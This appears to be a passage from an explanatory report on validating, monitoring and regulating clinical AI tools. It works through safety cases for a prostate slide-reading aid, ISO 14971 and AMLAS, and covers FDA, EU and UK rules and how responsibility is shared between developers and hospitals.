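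These figures measure differences rather than errors, because the study does not establish which output was correct. They come from one fairly small model, so the outputs of other models may differ less. Still, a hospital should not assume that a model tested on the vendor's computers will give the same answers on the hospital's. The hospital can keep a fixed set of a few hundred past cases and rerun them after any change to the scanner, image compression, record system, processors or model version. If the outputs stay the same, the hospital has quick reassurance that the software path still works. If they change, it needs to compare both sets of outputs with the known diagnoses before going live. This check needs no new labels, but it cannot detect a change in the patient population.

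### Who may switch the model off

An alarm is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, raised this problem at a November 2026 conference covered in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The hospital should let the clinician treating the patient override a single output. Someone with the authority to suspend the tool across a unit should be on duty at all hours, and should not have to consult the vendor first. Restarting the tool can wait for approval from a person or committee with the test results.

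Staff also need a way to work without the tool. If a screening programme has cut its reading staff because AI handles part of the work, switching the AI off could create a backlog that delays diagnoses. The plan should state who will read the extra images, and the hospital should practise carrying out the plan.

After suspending a model, the hospital must either repair it, using one of the remedies described earlier, or withdraw it. The hospital should repeat local validation and the silent trial on any updated model, even if the regulator has approved the update plan in advance. It should withdraw the model if the model cannot meet the original limits or if checking it takes more work than it saves.

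### The FDA's work with ECRI

US regulators do not yet have a standard way to measure how AI devices perform in everyday use. In 2025, the FDA asked the public for ideas. According to 24x7 Magazine, the American Hospital Association replied that oversight should focus on higher-risk devices and that the agency should address hospitals' lack of resources. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme at the agency that is developing tools to detect changes in inputs, monitor outputs and find out why performance has changed. Another US government programme, PRECISE-AI, aims to automate such monitoring, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools*.

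On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Two weeks earlier, Schabacker had described the work more modestly, saying that ECRI would help develop a way to evaluate the devices over time and was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable or budget.

ECRI also runs a network through which health-care staff report problems with medical devices. In August, ECRI (2026) extended it to errors involving AI, and by November the first reports had arrived. Such reports can alert other hospitals to a fault within days, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or how often staff used the device. The FDA project could provide that rate if participating hospitals count all uses and confirm enough diagnoses. It would be most valuable to small hospitals, as long as some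 of them take part and the results for each site remain visible.

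## Building the safety argument and meeting the regulators' demands

A hospital that has followed the steps so far has a robustness specification, accuracy figures for its own patients, results from a silent trial and a monitoring plan. It must then decide whether this evidence justifies using the model and set out its reasoning in a safety case. Britain's defence, nuclear and rail industries must write safety cases, and National Health Service (NHS) standards in England require them for health software, according to *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025).

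### From test results to a claim

The writer of a safety argument starts with a claim narrow enough to test. For example, the claim might be that pathologists at one named hospital can safely use version 3 of a slide-reading aid to check their own readings of prostate biopsies, on slides from one model of scanner. The writer then divides the claim into sub-claims and gives the evidence and the remaining doubt for each.

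| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The aid flags at least 95% of cancers here | A test on 200 local cancers | The test included few rare tumour types |
| Pathologists form their own opinion first | Software logs show that they lock their report before opening the aid's output | They may read less carefully if they expect the aid to catch mistakes |
| Each result reaches the right patient's record | Tests of the link between the two computer systems | A software update could break the link |
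| The hospital would notice a decline | A monitoring plan and a named person in charge | A fall in sensitivity could take months to detect |

The main claim holds only if all four sub-claims hold, so excellent accuracy cannot make up for results that reach the wrong patient. Engineers often draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom and the assumptions in boxes at the side.

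### ISO 14971, step by step

To find out which sub-claims they need, the writers have to know what could go wrong. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A manufacturer works through seven steps:

1. Write a plan, including which risks would be acceptable. The standard sets no numerical limits.
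2. Describe the intended use and foreseeable misuse, list the hazards, and estimate the risk from each.
3. Compare each risk with the limits in the plan.
4. Reduce the risks that are too high, check that each control works, and check that it creates no new hazard.
5. Weigh the overall remaining risk against the benefits.
6. Review the whole process before releasing the device.
7. Collect information after release, and reopen the analysis if it reveals a new problem.

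In step 4, manufacturers must consider safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. Warnings cost little to add but work only if busy people remember them.

### A slide-reading aid at a new hospital

Suppose a hospital diagnoses 400 prostate cancers a year and wants to introduce the aid. All the numbers here are invented. One row of its risk analysis might look like this:

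| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The aid marks a slide with cancer as "not suspicious" |
| Cause | The hospital's scanner differs from those at the centres where the manufacturer tested the aid |
| Harm | A pathologist abandons a correct diagnosis, and treatment starts late |
| Controls | Software rejects blurred slides, and pathologists lock their own report before seeing the output |
| Evidence | The aid missed 4 of 200 local cancers |
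| Remaining risk | Up to about one extra missed cancer a year |

To estimate the remaining risk, the hospital multiplies three numbers:

extra missed cancers = cancers × share the aid misses × share of those misses that mislead the pathologist

In the local test, the aid's miss rate was 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 5%. The hospital assumes that an error by the aid misleads 5% of pathologists who have already written their own report, and 20% of those who see the output while reading.

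| Extra missed cancers a year | Aid misses 2% | Aid misses 5% | Aid misses 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist reads first | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Pathologist reads with the output visible | 1.6 | 4.0 | 9.6 |

If the hospital had set a limit of one extra missed cancer a year, the first way of working would barely meet it at the cautious end of the confidence interval, and the second would not, even though the model is the same in both rows. The aid will also find some cancers that pathologists overlooked, and the hospital should weigh this benefit in step 5. The 5% and 20% are the weakest numbers, because few hospitals have measured how often their staff follow a wrong output.

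### Where the argument breaks

Now suppose the hospital skips the local test and relies on the manufacturer's results. Its argument would have three steps:

1. The aid missed 2% of cancers at three tested centres.
2. The new hospital resembles those centres in everything that affects the aid.
3. The aid will therefore miss about 2% of cancers at the new hospital.

If the new hospital uses a different scanner, the second step has no support. The first step is still true, and testing another 10,000 patients at the same three centres would make the 2% more precise, but it would not show how well the aid works on the new scanner. If the aid misses 12% of cancers there, it misses six times as many as the hospital expected.

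*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* similarly warns that its results do not establish equal performance in other populations. The tool, which reads prostate biopsies, missed no cancers in a test with 109 malignant slides, but even for similar slides, that result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. The tool also graded 47 of the 109 slides too high and only five too low. Overgrading can lead to unnecessary treatment, a hazard the miss rate does not measure.

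The hospital can fix the safety argument by testing the aid locally or by limiting the claim to slides from a scanner the manufacturer tested. It could also rescan old slides on both scanners, although this would not test the effect of differences in staining or patients.

### AMLAS, the York method

ISO 14971 covers all medical devices, from syringes to software, and gives little help with training data or model selection. A team at the University of York developed a method for addressing both, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) contains the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal article, describes the method's six stages. The last column of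 the table applies these stages to the slide-reading aid.

| Stage | What the team does | Slide-reading aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Works out what the model must do to keep the whole system safe | Flag cancer on prostate biopsies at this hospital |
| 2. Requirements | Turns this into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Flag 95% of cancers, with weak or strong stain |
| 3. Data | Shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Include slides from the hospital's scanner, with checked labels |
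| 4. Learning | Records and justifies the choices made in training | Explain the choice of encoder and threshold |
| 5. Verification | Has independent people test the model on new data | Concentrate on tiny tumours and poor slides |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the model in the real system and monitors it | Rerun the tests on the hospital's computers |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for that part of the safety case. If stage 5 fails, the team may have to go back and collect more data or rewrite the requirements. Paterson and colleagues want the data for stage 5 to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, chosen with "an adversarial mindset". The data do not have to be balanced.

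The second stage is easy to get wrong. In Paterson and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. The team turns this and two other requirements into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The team must then show that any model reaching 0.90 also meets the three original requirements, because a combined score can be high even when one kind of error is too common.

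In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. They defined four unsafe decisions, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high, and then retrained the model with a penalty for each.

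| Who decides | Unsafe decisions among 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 |
| Original model | 20,079 |
| Retrained model | 18,929 |

The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, a modest gain that was measured on the training data. Some of the clinicians' decisions counted as unsafe may have been reasonable, since patients with brain injuries, for example, may need high blood pressure. The study is more useful as an example of how a list of hazards can change the way a team trains a model.

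Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models trained on labelled examples, not for large language models. They also list open questions, including how to choose precise safety metrics and how to keep the evidence valid over a system's life. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that such methods do not fully address how clinicians and AI work together. In the slide-reading example, that interaction made a fourfold difference to the risk. Paterson and colleagues accept that a team must combine AMLAS with methods that cover the wider system.

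### A published safety case for prostate biopsies

Jia and colleagues wrote a safety case for a slide-reading aid, the Paige Prostate Suite, at one of three NHS sites trying it out. Regulators had already authorised its cancer-detection module, but using a tool in a hospital can create hazards that nobody foresaw during development.

The team first mapped the route of a biopsy from the patient to the final report. At each point, it asked what would happen if information were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. The team identified eight hazards this way and rated them by judgement.

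| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid calls a cancerous slide benign | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| The aid calls a benign slide suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| It points to benign tissue on a cancerous slide | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Its map leaves out part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Its map includes benign tissue as well as the tumour | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
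| Its map marks only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Its cancer grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Its output arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The analysis found a source of error in the hospital's own set-up that a test of the model's accuracy would never have revealed. The hospital did not want Paige's software to have access to patients' identities, so its systems removed them before sending each slide. This created a risk that a result would come back to the wrong patient's record. To control this risk, the team created a unique link for each patient, which pathologists use to open the results.

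The mapping also showed why an error on one slide may not harm the patient. The laboratory cuts three thin sections from each tissue block and puts them on two slides, and a patient usually has several samples. If the aid misses cancer on one slide, it may still flag another from the same patient.

The ratings are less convincing. "Low" does not correspond to a number, and "moderate" covers both a missed cancer and a map that marks too much tissue. The controls listed for incomplete or inaccurate maps and differing grades are model testing, training and instructions, with no protective measure built into the workflow. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige, which had knowledge the team needed but also an interest in the result.

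*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* gives results from the three sites, where pathologists used the aid on 1,049 of 1,613 cases. In the early phases, they locked their own report before seeing the aid's output, which then led them to change the diagnosis or grade of 21 of 386 patients. Five of these changes could have affected treatment. This is good evidence that the aid can be useful, but weaker evidence about rare harms, because even if none of the 386 patients had been harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1%.

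### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the dangers that caused the fire.

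AMLAS partly addresses this criticism. Its verification stage requires independent testers and deliberately difficult data, and its templates require the team to state its assumptions. A critic can challenge a stated assumption about scanners more easily than one left implicit in 40 test reports. But if the developers choose the hazards and requirements, the independent testers may still check the wrong things.

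The objection is a good reason to change how teams write safety cases but not to abandon them, because the hospital has to decide whether to use the model either way. The hospital could pay someone outside the project to write the case against using the model, and give that person access to the same data and the right to request new tests. The final document should then include any objections the team could not answer.

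### What US law requires

In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The law exempts some software whose recommendations clinicians can check for themselves, but not software that analyses medical images.

A device on the 510(k) route must be "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any differences in technology do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, as Paige's detection module did in 2021, and can then serve as the comparison for later products. The highest-risk devices need full premarket approval. Similarity to an earlier device does not show that a product will work with a particular hospital's scanners, so the hospital still needs its own safety argument.

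These rules are poorly suited to models that developers keep retraining. KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026) notes that the device framework dates from 1976. In 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan does not need a new submission for each change.

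For the slide-reading aid, the plan might allow retraining for one new scanner, as long as the new version flags at least 95% of cancers on that scanner and does no worse on the old ones. The plan could not let the manufacturer turn the aid into a tool that decides which slides can go unread, because that would be a new intended use.

The FDA has no finished rules specifically for generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper introduced the two risk scales described earlier. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper, which cover AI agents and the evaluation of devices before and after they reach the market. The FDA's official consultation page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper does not propose a policy change. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500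 responses. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### The EU and the UK

The EU regulates most medical software under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments have authorised to assess devices. A slide-reading aid comes under the companion regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which puts tests for cancer in the second-highest of four classes.

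Under the EU's AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers will have to meet further requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the 2024 text, these requirements apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed that most of them should not apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers therefore need to check the amended text, but those that prepare for the 2027 date will be ready in any case.

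Great Britain still relies on its Medical Devices Regulations of 2002, which put much medical software in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more of this software into higher classes. Its first major reform took effect on 16 June 2025 and strengthened manufacturers' duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care. Harvey sees more oversight moving from approval into everyday use in all three places during 2026, and warns that this will help only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

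Software used only in research largely falls outside device law because its maker does not intend it for diagnosing or treating patients. The AI Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A gene-ranking model in a laboratory therefore needs no device authorisation, but the rules for investigational devices may apply if researchers use its output to decide which patients receive a treatment in a trial.

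### Who should be responsible

In October 2026, groups representing hospitals and doctors urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. Their main argument is that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also wants manufacturers to be accountable and supports pre-authorised change plans (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The argument for holding manufacturers accountable is strong where a failure comes from the model itself, because a doctor cannot inspect the training data or find a hidden shortcut, and many small hospitals cannot afford to look for one.

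Developers base their case on the fact that a device's risk depends on how people use it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of device makers, foundation-model developers and health systems. The Chamber wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. It also warns that sharp lines between risk categories would encourage manufacturers to design products around those lines instead of the real risks, and that badly judged rules could delay useful tools.

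The Chamber's point about human review implies that hospitals share responsibility for safety. If a device is acceptable only because a pathologist checks its output, its safety depends partly on the hospital that employs the pathologist. The NHS safety case supports the developers here too. The risk of mixing up patients arose from the hospital's own requirement to remove their identities, so Paige could not have prevented it alone.

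Generative AI adds a third party, the company that supplies the foundation model. Under one idea in the FDA's paper, this company could file technical information about its model with the agency, and device makers could refer to it. Applied Clinical Trials explains that such a file would not authorise any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show its own product was safe and effective.

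The fairest division makes each party responsible for what it controls. The developer should answer for the model's performance under the conditions it has declared, and the hospital for keeping to those conditions, training its staff and watching for decline. England's health service already has a version of this. Makers of health software follow one safety standard, the organisations that use it follow another, DCB0160, and each must write its own safety case. This division works only if developers disclose which scanners and patients they tested the model on and which failures they know about, because otherwise a hospital cannot tell whether it is within the declared conditions.
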